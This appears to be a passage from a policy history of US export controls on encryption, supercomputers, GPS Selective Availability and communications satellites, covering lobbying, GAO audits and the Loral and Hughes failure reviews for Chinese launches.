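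The new rule also spared the government a possible defeat in the Bernstein case. The appeals court had withdrawn its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the appeal, but in April 2000 it sent the case back to the lower court because the regulations had changed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Supreme Court never decided whether the old controls had been constitutional.

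### Which pressure mattered most

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in early 2021, including former officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA. Most credited industry with much of the victory. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only Richard George of the NSA said industry had little influence, and he credited the court rulings and public anger about privacy.

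About a fifth of the people approached agreed to talk, and they were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. The interviews also concerned the end of key escrow in about 1997, two years before the export limits fell. McConnell recalls that policy papers never mentioned the court cases, but he left the committee in 1997, so he could not have seen the reaction to the 1999 appeal ruling.

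The courts are a plausible cause of the reversal, which came four months after that ruling. The January rule was also especially lenient on freely published source code, which exporters could post online after notifying the government. But the ruling covered only source code. A government worried mainly about losing in court could have lifted the limits on source code and kept them on finished products such as Microsoft's. Instead it lifted the limits on both, and the companies had lobbied about the finished products.

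Technical change had made the old limits hard to justify. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could download PGP or buy a foreign product, and programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and alter. But the controls still kept strong encryption out of the mass-market products that most people used, which was the NSA's main concern. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

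Another theory is that the intelligence agencies could accept losing the public argument because they had other ways to read encrypted communications. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described an NSA programme called BULLRUN, which weakened commercial encryption products and standards. According to a British document from 2010, the agency's aggressive effort dated from the previous decade. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert access after losing the public argument. If so, the secret programmes resulted from the relaxation of controls and did not cause it.

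Some evidence suggests that the agencies' resistance had softened earlier. Diffie and Landau report that the agencies became less vocal as key-recovery proposals came to serve the police more than the NSA. Reinsch recalled thinking that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli or Russian one that officials knew nothing about. But *The New York Times* reported in 1999 that the White House had acted despite pressure from the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

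Commercial pressure best explains why the controls were relaxed so broadly and at that time. The relaxation came just as SAFE was heading for the House floor and Gore was seeking Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The armed forces had a commercial interest too, because they wanted to save money by buying ordinary software, and companies had little reason to put strong encryption in products they couldn't export. The market argument did not have to be correct to succeed. Baker says that "nobody looked too closely" at whether foreigners would refuse escrowed products, because nobody would have trusted the NSA's view of the market.

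### What stayed controlled

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost everywhere. Most new products still needed a technical review before sale, but a company that heard nothing within 30 days could start selling to private buyers. Some exporters had to report their sales afterwards. Foreign governments could buy retail products freely but needed a licence for anything more specialised. The embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained. These conditions preserved two of the things the NSA wanted, an early look at new products and some control over the equipment that secures national communications networks.

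After the European Union decided to free encryption exports to its close trading partners, American companies feared falling behind European competitors. In October 2000 a final version of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* loosened the rule further, removing the waiting period and the distinction between government and private buyers for exports to the EU and eight other countries. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not reverse the policy. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but found no support from the Bush administration or his colleagues and dropped the idea within weeks.

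In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still contained the weak encryption designed to meet 1990s export limits, and that an attacker could trick them into using it. Kehl and colleagues report that breaking its keys took only hours by then.

### The dispute over intrusion software

A similar fight began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its control list. European companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma had sold spyware to repressive governments, and the members wanted to restrict that trade. They defined intrusion software as code that evades a device's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate such code, and the know-how for developing it.

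Security companies use much of the same know-how to protect their customers. They write code that exploits a flaw to prove it exists, and they send the details to colleagues and software makers in other countries. The Commerce Department's version of the rule, proposed in May 2015, covered tools for testing a network's defences and would have required licences for every destination except Canada. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Symantec and other security companies formed a coalition against the proposal, and the department received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical. In December, 125 members of the House asked the White House to reconsider.

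The companies could argue that the rule would make computers less safe as well as reduce their sales, so the government was no longer the only side with a security argument. In 2016 the United States agreed to renegotiate the international text and added security researchers to its delegation. In December 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted sharing information about software flaws and responding to cyberattacks, and narrowed the definition of the controlled software. American rules that took effect in March 2022 allow most of this trade without a licence, but still require one for many sales to governments in countries such as China and Russia.

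## Computers: a performance limit that kept rising

The government eventually stopped limiting key length in retail encryption, but it kept its limit on the speed of exported computers and raised it repeatedly. Between January 1996 and January 2002, the maximum speed of a computer that a civilian buyer in China or Russia could import without a licence rose 27-fold.

Meteorologists use supercomputers to forecast the weather, and weapons designers use them to simulate nuclear explosions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that controlling them was fairly simple before the 1990s, because the world had only a few and American firms made almost all of them. By the end of the 1990s, makers of ordinary business computers were running into the same performance limit.

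### The measure and the country tiers

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was a top speed calculated from a formula, not a measure of how fast a machine would run a particular program. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. The department raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by how risky it thought computer sales to them were. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, described the rules in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998).

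| Tier | Countries | When a sale needed a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | For almost any computer, and officials expected to refuse |

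The two limits for Tier 3 left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military. Some officials and companies told GAO that exporters lacked the information to do this, particularly about buyers in China. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations after 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 then rose five times.

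| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit for military buyers rose from 2,000 to 6,500 in January 2000. That August the administration stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers and applied the 28,000 limit to everyone in Tier 3. The limit for military buyers had risen 95-fold in six years. The government could still block the sale of any computer, whatever its speed, to a programme developing weapons of mass destruction.

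For civilian buyers, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in 72 months, doubling about every 15 months on average. At the rate of the first three and a half years, it would have taken more than four years to double, but from July 1999 it doubled about every eight months.

### Faster chips explain only half of the later rise

A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor, sold in 1998, rated about 408 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Those figures imply that performance doubled every 15 to 19 months, so over the six years the limit rose about as fast as the performance of ordinary computers.

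Officials had little choice about the first increase, because the old limits would soon have required licenses for desktop computers. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) lists the ratings of processors on sale that October. Single chips from AMD and Motorola already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the limit for military buyers. A machine with eight Intel Xeon processors reached 8,983 MTOPS, well above the old civilian limit.

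After 1999, though, the limit rose faster than chip performance. Officials based the 12,300 limit on a machine with eight Intel processors, each rated at about 1,750 MTOPS, which they expected to reach the market in mid-2000. They based the 190,000 limit on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each rated at about 6,500 MTOPS. The chips had become 3.7 times faster, and the number of chips in the machine had quadrupled. Measured in doublings, about half of the increase came from faster chips and half from a decision to let larger machines be exported without a licence.

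### Linking small computers together

Buyers could also exceed the limit by connecting many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Software divides a problem into parts, each computer works on its own part, and a network carries the results between them. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO reported that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president had just announced.

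Clustering was cheap. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that it added 10% to 30% to the price of the computers, and some of the software was free on the internet. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had already built a cluster. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had listed as a weapons risk, was advertising a system made from linked workstations.

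A cluster was still an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Running one took more skill than building it, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some problems also don't divide into parts that separate machines can solve at the same time. Defense Department officials disagreed about how much these limits mattered. The department's science and technology office thought clusters had made all the computer controls ineffective, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought countries of concern still faced serious obstacles.

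Clusters also exposed the weakness of MTOPS as a measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. A computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines in a cluster gave a misleading total because it left out the time the machines spent exchanging results. Government and industry experts told GAO in 2000 that the measure was no longer valid.

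### The computer makers' campaign

The industry wanted the limits raised often and preferably abolished. When the administration announced an increase in early 2000, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called it a "temporary reprieve". The group also said that focusing on MTOPS was "pointless" and asked Congress to shorten the waiting period for future changes (CCIA 2000).

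Immediate sales were a small part of what the companies stood to gain. Of the 3,967 high-performance computers that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997, only 220 went to Tier 3 countries. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one. But industry representatives told Defense Department officials that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit was not raised.

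GAO found little sign of those competitors in 1998. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Three Japanese firms competed with them worldwide, but two said they had sold nothing to Tier 3 countries, and Japan had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea and that the test should be whether buyers could get the machines anywhere, including from American suppliers. By that standard, every American sale was evidence that the product was already available, which made the controls easier to attack. The government's arms-control agency noted that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

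The increase to 190,000 followed an August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of manufacturers and trade associations. The administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys, whose director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition, was making one. Several of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for such a powerful machine.

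Olson's theory would predict this, since a company with a product just above the limit had a strong reason to organise the campaign. That doesn't show that Unisys wrote the policy. The Commerce Department said it was also responding to a proposal from most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to drop computer controls. GAO replied that the officials who prepared the change had confirmed that the industry's letter prompted it.

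### Congress tries to slow the increases

In November 1997 Congress used the annual defence act to tighten the rules for Tier 3. Exporters had to give ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the sale needed a licence if the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. American officials also had to check every such computer after delivery.

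The waiting period delayed changes to the notification level, but the president could still raise the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately, as he did in July 1999. In 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

The notices produced few objections. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for Tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China. GAO estimated that only 141 of them might have been going to military or other sensitive users. Checks after delivery also worked poorly, because an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating. China allowed no checks until 1998 and then decided when they could take place. By January 2002 the United States had more than 700 checks outstanding in China, some for machines no longer fast enough to need a licence.

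The act was more effective at preventing the limit's abolition. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls, but he kept them because the law required them. That December the United States told its Wassenaar partners that it couldn't support a European proposal to scrap the MTOPS limit, partly for the same reason. In May 2003 the House rejected an attempt to repeal the act's computer provisions, by 217 votes to 207. A majority in Congress was apparently willing to let the limit rise but not to remove it.

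### What the auditors found, and the replies

GAO repeatedly found that officials had not established whether they could still control the machines or what an adversary could do with them.

The 1996 limits were based mainly on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. GAO found no data behind these conclusions. The study suggested, for example, that a product might become too common to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if computers at least twice as fast were already uncontrollable.

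The Stanford researchers were supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the computers, but they said the government had too little information. The Defense Department made no assessment of its own. The department replied that the study was only one of its many sources and that it had considered the risks. GAO reviewed the other sources officials named and found no such analysis in them.

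The Commerce Department argued more convincingly that a lack of computing power seldom held back a weapons programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A country that could not build an F-22 therefore evidently lacked something other than computing power. The argument was weaker for nuclear weapons in countries that had data from past tests. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that faster computers could help China's programme most, especially under a ban on testing. In 2001, when the limit had reached 85,000 MTOPS, it found that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers.

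The justifications for later increases had similar gaps. In August 2000 the administration discussed 22 military uses of computers below the new limit, although the study it relied on had identified 172. The Commerce Department did no formal study of foreign availability for the 2002 increase, and its officials said industry had made its case informally. Defense officials acknowledged that the new limit, 190,000 MTOPS, was based on the market and on what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

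The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but thought they missed the point. It argued that weapons designers could do nearly all the same work on uncontrolled computers if they were willing to wait slightly longer. The Commerce Department quoted GAO's 2000 finding that clusters had made the controls ineffective. GAO replied that clusters required time and effort from their owners, and that raising the limit removed that burden.

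Both sides were partly right. Clusters made it impossible to deny China a given amount of computing power, but the controls could still delay China in getting it. Nobody had measured the delay, so nobody knew whether it justified the controls. The administration's case was weakest on timing, because in 2002 it lifted the licence requirement for a machine that hardly anyone was selling yet.

### The 2006 formula

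In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure the Wassenaar members had approved the previous December. The new measure counts only the high-precision arithmetic that scientific work requires. MTOPS had also counted the simpler operations that ordinary chips use for video and sound, which could make those chips look twice as capable for scientific work as they were.

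The new formula also weights processors by design. A vector processor, a specialised kind found in some supercomputers, applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers. The formula multiplies its speed by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. The bureau set the Tier 3 limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A machine capable of two trillion operations per second would therefore score 0.6 trillion with ordinary processors and need no licence, but 1.8 trillion with vector processors and need one.

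The bureau based the limit partly on the clusters China had already built. By this time the control affected very little trade. The bureau expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90% over the next six months, a drop of only six applications.

The weighting helped separate machines with a mass market from those without one. Industry experts had told GAO in 2000 that the world bought only about 300 traditional vector supercomputers a year. Few companies made them, and owners often needed the manufacturer's support, so officials had a reasonable chance of tracking them. But the limit still went out of date. The bureau's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* raised it after a report to Congress in February 2011, and the *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*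 (2016) raised it again.

Each revision of a fixed limit, whether on supercomputers or AI chips, gives companies another chance to argue for a higher number. Experts suggested to GAO that licences be required only for computers powerful enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest, so that the limit would rise automatically. Another alternative was to tie the limit to commercial sales. One official called this flawed because it would ignore national security, although the government was already basing its limits on what companies expected to sell.

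A limit that rose automatically with the market would have reduced the lobbying over each increase, but it would have protected only a lead in computing power over other countries. If a weapon requires a particular amount of computing power, such a limit will eventually let an adversary buy that much.

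## GPS: why the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal

Controls on encryption and computers depended on stopping products at a border. Restricting GPS was simpler, because the Air Force ran the satellites and could make every civilian receiver in the world less accurate by sending the satellites a command. The government did this for most of the 1990s, then stopped in May 2000, six years before its own deadline.

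### How timing signals give a position

GPS has 24 satellites, each of which continuously broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver subtracts the time a signal left the satellite from the time it arrived, then multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get the distance. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Cheap receivers don't have one, so they use a fourth satellite. The four measurements let them solve for their three coordinates and the error in their clock.

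The method is very sensitive to timing. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by 30 metres. The degradation feature, called Selective Availability, took advantage of this by making small, varying changes to the satellites' clocks ("dithering"). It also altered the orbital data they broadcast. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing paper, this caused horizontal errors of around 100 metres, which varied in a way that kept users from quickly averaging them out. Military receivers had a key that let them remove the errors.

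The Pentagon built GPS mainly for its own forces. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and President Reagan promised that civil aviation could use the system for free. The civilian signal turned out to be more accurate than military planners had expected, and they feared that an enemy would use it to guide weapons. In March 1990 they switched on Selective Availability, which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate.

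### Differential GPS and the agencies that paid for it

Users soon had a way around the errors called differential GPS, which uses a receiver at a location that surveyors have measured exactly. A computer there calculates how far away each satellite should be and compares this with the distance the receiver measures. If a satellite appears to be 60 metres too far away, the station broadcasts a correction, and a nearby ship subtracts 60 metres from its own measurement for that satellite before working out its position. This works because a wrong satellite clock affects both receivers equally. The correction also removes most of the error caused by the atmosphere, which is similar for receivers that are close together.

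The station's operator didn't need the military key, or even to know that the error was deliberate. Selective Availability only meant that the station had to send corrections more often, because the deliberate error kept changing. The National Research Council (1995) calculated that without Selective Availability, a correction for a satellite's clock would stay accurate to within 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes.

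| Signal | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian, degraded | 100 metres |
| Civilian, not degraded (1995 estimate) | 10 to 30 metres |
| Military | 21 metres |
| Civilian with differential corrections | 1 to 7 metres |

A civilian with a correction could therefore get a better position than a soldier using the military signal alone.

Some of the biggest investors in correcting the degraded signal were other parts of the American government. In 1994 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced plans for a nationwide correction system, which caused "great concern" at the Pentagon, according to the Clinton Library. The Coast Guard began broadcasting free corrections near coasts and harbours. *Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (McGee, 1999), a US Army monograph, pointed out that the Defense Department was degrading the signal while the Transportation Department was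 fielding equipment to correct it. In 2000 the Transportation Department was spending $100 million to $120 million on these systems, an official said at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on the decision to stop degrading the signal.

The agencies spent only part of that money correcting the errors the Pentagon had added to the signal. An aircraft landing in fog needs a position accurate to about a metre and an immediate warning if a satellite fails, and GPS alone could provide neither, even without those errors. The agencies kept their systems running after the degradation ended. But Selective Availability did make the FAA's system more complicated and expensive.

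### The Gulf War and the reviews of 1995

The Pentagon designed Selective Availability for wartime, but the military turned it off in September 1990, after only six months, as American forces gathered for the war against Iraq. Many troops were carrying commercial receivers, which the degradation made less accurate. Commanders chose to give their own troops more accurate position data even though Iraq would get it too. The military turned the feature back on in July 1991 then, for the same reason as before, turned it off again for the operation in Haiti in 1994–95.

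Congress ordered an independent study, which the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council published as *The Global Positioning System* (1995). James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, chaired one of its two panels. Both panels recommended turning the degradation off immediately and, after three years, removing the option to restore it.

Opponents of degrading the signal mainly argued that an enemy capable of building a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a differential station to correct the degraded signal. Defense officials replied that enemies were more likely to use the ordinary signal because it was easier, and that American forces could find and destroy local stations or jam their broadcasts. The Research Council's committee answered that a weapon accurate to 100 metres could already do significant damage, so American forces would need to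 jam the civilian signal in a war zone whether or not it was degraded. Jamming would also defeat differential GPS.

Jamming the civilian signal would also have hampered most military receivers, which had to find that signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one. The committee thought that the forces could learn to operate without it in under three years, and that the technology for better receivers already existed. In its view, Selective Availability had become a "crutch" that kept the Pentagon from doing this work. Civilian dependence on GPS was also making it harder to increase the error in a crisis, since doing so could endanger aircraft and ships.

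RAND, a research institute, studied the same question for the White House and reached a more cautious conclusion. In *The Global Positioning System*, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) agreed that differential GPS was weakening the case for degrading the signal in peacetime. But they advised keeping the feature until the military had demonstrated another way to deny GPS to an enemy and the government had consulted its allies. They thought the degradation made little difference to missiles such as the Scud, whose main accuracy problems would remain even with better GPS signals, but they were more worried about cruise missiles.

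They also doubted that the commercial benefit would be as large as supporters expected. Buyers who needed precision could already get corrections, and falling prices were driving sales much more than accuracy was. They reported an industry forecast that worldwide equipment sales would grow from $510 million in 1993 to $8.47 billion in 2000.

### From the 1996 directive to the order of May 2000

Congress had begun to press the Pentagon. A provision in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the secretary of defense submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilian users. The plan also had to cover receivers that were harder to jam and give dates by which everything would be ready.

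About five weeks before that deadline, the White House published its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). The government intended to end the degradation "within a decade", after giving the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue degrading the signal. The policy also required the Pentagon to develop ways of preventing hostile use without unduly disrupting civilian use. The manufacturers' trade association, the US GPS Industry Council, welcomed the policy and told FlightGlobal that foreign customers could "now make confident investment decisions".

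In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the military's joint staff to plan for the end of Selective Availability. The review took 14 months and involved all four services and the main intelligence agencies. In February 2000, just after a final successful test of blocking GPS in one region, the joint staff recommended turning the degradation off.

President Clinton received a memo on the decision on 28 April from his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and his science adviser, Neal Lane. The Clinton Library (2026) has published the declassified file. Berger and Lane quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen's judgement that degrading the signal had "minimal military utility", which was far outweighed by the economic and international benefits of stopping. Their staff had told them that the decision was "not risk-free", but that enemy weapons using GPS for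 targeting had not appeared as expected. Clinton signed the order the same day, and the satellites stopped adding errors just after midnight Washington time on 2 May.

The improvement was immediate and required no new equipment. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95% of positions measured in Kentucky fell within 45 metres of the centre on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. Government surveyors took the measurements with a high-grade receiver, so ordinary users would have seen larger errors.

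### Demand, regional denial and Galileo

The White House justified the decision largely by its commercial benefits. Its fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, forecast that the market would double to more than $16 billion in three years. But the market had already reached $8 billion while the government was degrading the signal. This supports the RAND researchers' view that most buyers were not waiting for better accuracy, and it means that market growth alone cannot explain why the restriction ended in 2000 rather than 1995.

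The new ability to block GPS regionally explains the timing better. Money said that only the lack of this ability had held up the decision, and the government acted six years early because the military had finished the work sooner than planned. As a defence official, he had good reason to describe the change as a military decision, but the dates support his account. The order came ten weeks after the joint staff's report, and the RAND researchers had recommended the same sequence in 1995.

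The Pentagon could have kept degrading the GPS signal worldwide alongside regional denial. It stopped because the degradation harmed civilian users a great deal and protected very little. The 1996 directive that set the deadline and ordered the work on alternatives had civilian and commercial use among its main goals. Civilian and commercial demand led the government to plan an end to the restriction, and regional denial made it easier for the military to agree because it spared most users.

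The administration was less open about Galileo, the satellite navigation system that European governments were considering. At the press briefing, a reporter asked whether rival systems had prompted the decision. James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, replied that they were "not really a driver". Three days earlier, Berger and Lane had told Clinton that acting now might influence the Europeans, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development."

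Galileo probably affected the timing more than the decision itself, since the United States had promised in 1996 to end the degradation. But concern about rivals was older than Galileo. The 1995 panels had warned that foreign governments distrusted a system whose accuracy the American military could change at will, and might therefore build their own. The concern was both commercial and military, because a rival system would have taken sales from American companies and given potential enemies a signal that Washington didn't control. If discouraging Galileo was a main purpose, the decision failed, because Europe built the system and began offering services in 2016.

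The public record may understate the military reasons. The Clinton Library still withholds nearly all of Cohen's own memo to Berger and Lane, including the part that would show how he weighed the threat.

The evidence is mixed on whether equipment makers or other organised users led the campaign, as Olson's theory would predict. Seven American manufacturers formed the GPS Industry Council in 1991, and Baker said the industry wanted better accuracy because it would sell more receivers. But when the National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council surveyed companies, the companies' first request was for a stable policy. Some businesses profited from the degradation by selling corrections. The Transportation Department was at least as important an advocate as the industry. It had its own budget and systems at stake, and from 1996 it and the Defense Department jointly chaired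 the board that managed GPS. Scattered users therefore had an organised representative inside the government, which Olson's account of private lobbying leaves out.

### What the government kept

Clinton's order left the encrypted military signal in place. Encryption prevents enemies from using that signal and makes it harder for them to deceive American receivers with a false one. Enemies must therefore rely on the civilian signal, which American forces can jam while still using their own. Export rules continued to treat as arms any receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, a combination that suits missiles and very few civilian customers.

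The order also barred the Pentagon from doing anything that would prevent it from restoring Selective Availability. Removing the feature from the satellites would have been expensive, and Berger and Lane thought the feature might be useful against an unexpected threat. But restoring the degradation would have been politically difficult, because people would have come to depend on the better signal. Its supporters had given this as a reason for leaving it on in 1995.

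The government did not resume degrading the civilian signal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within a week, the board that managed GPS announced that the policy had not changed, and it gave a similar assurance in March 2003, as the United States invaded Iraq. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to degrade the signal worldwide, so that this ability would disappear as the older satellites wore out.

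## Communications satellites: relaxed in 1996, tightened in 1999, relaxed in 2014

The government never resumed degrading the civilian GPS signal, but it did retighten its rules on exporting communications satellites. The Clinton administration loosened them in 1996, after years of lobbying by satellite makers. In 1998, Congress passed a law that reversed the change starting in March 1999 and took away the president's power to loosen the rules again. The government relaxed the rules a second time in 2014, but still didn't allow the Chinese launches that the companies had originally wanted.

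### Cheap launches from China

A company buying a communications satellite must also pay for a rocket and insurance, so cheaper launches help satellite makers win sales. In September 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American satellites. A 1995 agreement allowed China to launch 11 more into geostationary orbit, the high orbit most communications satellites use, at prices up to 15% below those of Western competitors. China was also becoming a customer for satellites, as Kan (2003) shows in *China*, a Congressional Research Service history of the dispute.

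After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress barred launching American satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president declared a launch to be in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton granted 13 waivers, covering 20 projects. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. The State Department thought the sanctions blocked every satellite export, while the Commerce Department thought they blocked none. That November the White House cleared two satellites that Commerce licensed and held back five that State licensed, so a sale could depend on which department handled it.

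The manufacturers lobbied hard against the sanctions. Norman Augustine, the chairman of Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Gore that the sanctions made American companies look like "an unreliable supplier". C. Michael Armstrong, the head of Hughes, asked Clinton to review them. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites.

In 1992 the Bush administration transferred licensing of simpler satellites to the Commerce Department, while the State Department kept those with any of nine sensitive features. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* reports that companies preferred Commerce because it weighed economic interests alongside security and had 90 days to decide, whereas State's reviews had no deadline. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided to keep the remaining satellites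 under State's control. President Clinton overruled him in March 1996, and those satellites moved to Commerce that November.

### The Intelsat 708 crash and the failure reviews

The events that undid this relaxation began a month before Clinton's decision. On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket took off carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. The rocket tipped over, flew roughly level with the ground for 22 seconds and hit a hillside, destroying a nearby village. China reported six deaths, but the true number was probably higher.

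Chinese rockets had now destroyed three American-built satellites in just over three years. Insurers wanted outsiders to check China's explanation before covering more launches, so the Chinese launch company invited Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to lead a review. His team, which included engineers from Loral and Hughes, met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing and wrote a report of about 200 pages. Loral had no licence for this work, and no American officials attended the meetings.

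China had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The reviewers thought this didn't fully explain the flight data, and they suggested two other places where the fault might be. Chinese engineers tested all three possibilities and traced the fault to one of the places the reviewers suggested. The Defense Department concluded that the review had very likely led them to it. Loral's staff had faxed the report to China in May 1996 without showing it to the U.S. government first. A Defense Department analyst learned of the review from a trade newspaper.

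Hughes had done an earlier review after a Chinese rocket destroyed its Apstar-2 satellite in January 1995. The Defense Department later found that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on a rocket's nose cone. A licensing officer at Commerce had approved releasing Hughes's report without consulting State or Defense.

This help mattered because China developed its Long March rockets alongside its long-range missiles. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in satellite rockets and missiles and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

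Officials disagreed about how much harm the companies had done. A Defense Department study concluded in 1997 that the companies had damaged national security. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other foreign sources had probably mattered more. But it concluded that the information could help China improve its present and future missiles. Reviewers from several agencies worried most that Chinese engineers had learned how Western engineers diagnose a failure, since they could apply the same methods to any rocket or missile. China later reported 28 successful launches in a row, which is consistent with that concern but can't show how much of the improvement came from American advice.

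The Hughes case was a good argument against leaving such decisions to Commerce, but the Loral case was not, because State had licensed the export of Intelsat 708 and the review took place before the 1996 transfer. In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a CSIS commentary, Hoffner (2020) says several congressional officials blamed the looser rules for the breach. Hoffner also mistakenly puts the crash after the transfer, which makes their explanation look stronger than it was.

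### Congress puts satellites back under ITAR

The affair became public in April 1998, when *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Two months earlier, Clinton had granted a waiver for Chinasat-8, another Loral satellite, even though the department had warned that this could damage any prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Investigators reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton's decision.

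In May 1998 the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. In June it voted 409 to 10 to create a committee of inquiry under Representative Christopher Cox. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban but agreed to return all commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list. Clinton signed the change into law on 17 October as part of the annual defence act.

The Cox committee's report came too late to explain why Congress passed the new restrictions, though it may have made them harder to repeal. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified version in December 1998, and a declassified version appeared in May 1999 as the House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People’s Republic of China*. The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had deliberately acted without the licence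 they needed in 1996, and that China had been working to acquire advanced American technology for at least 20 years. Both companies denied breaking the law.

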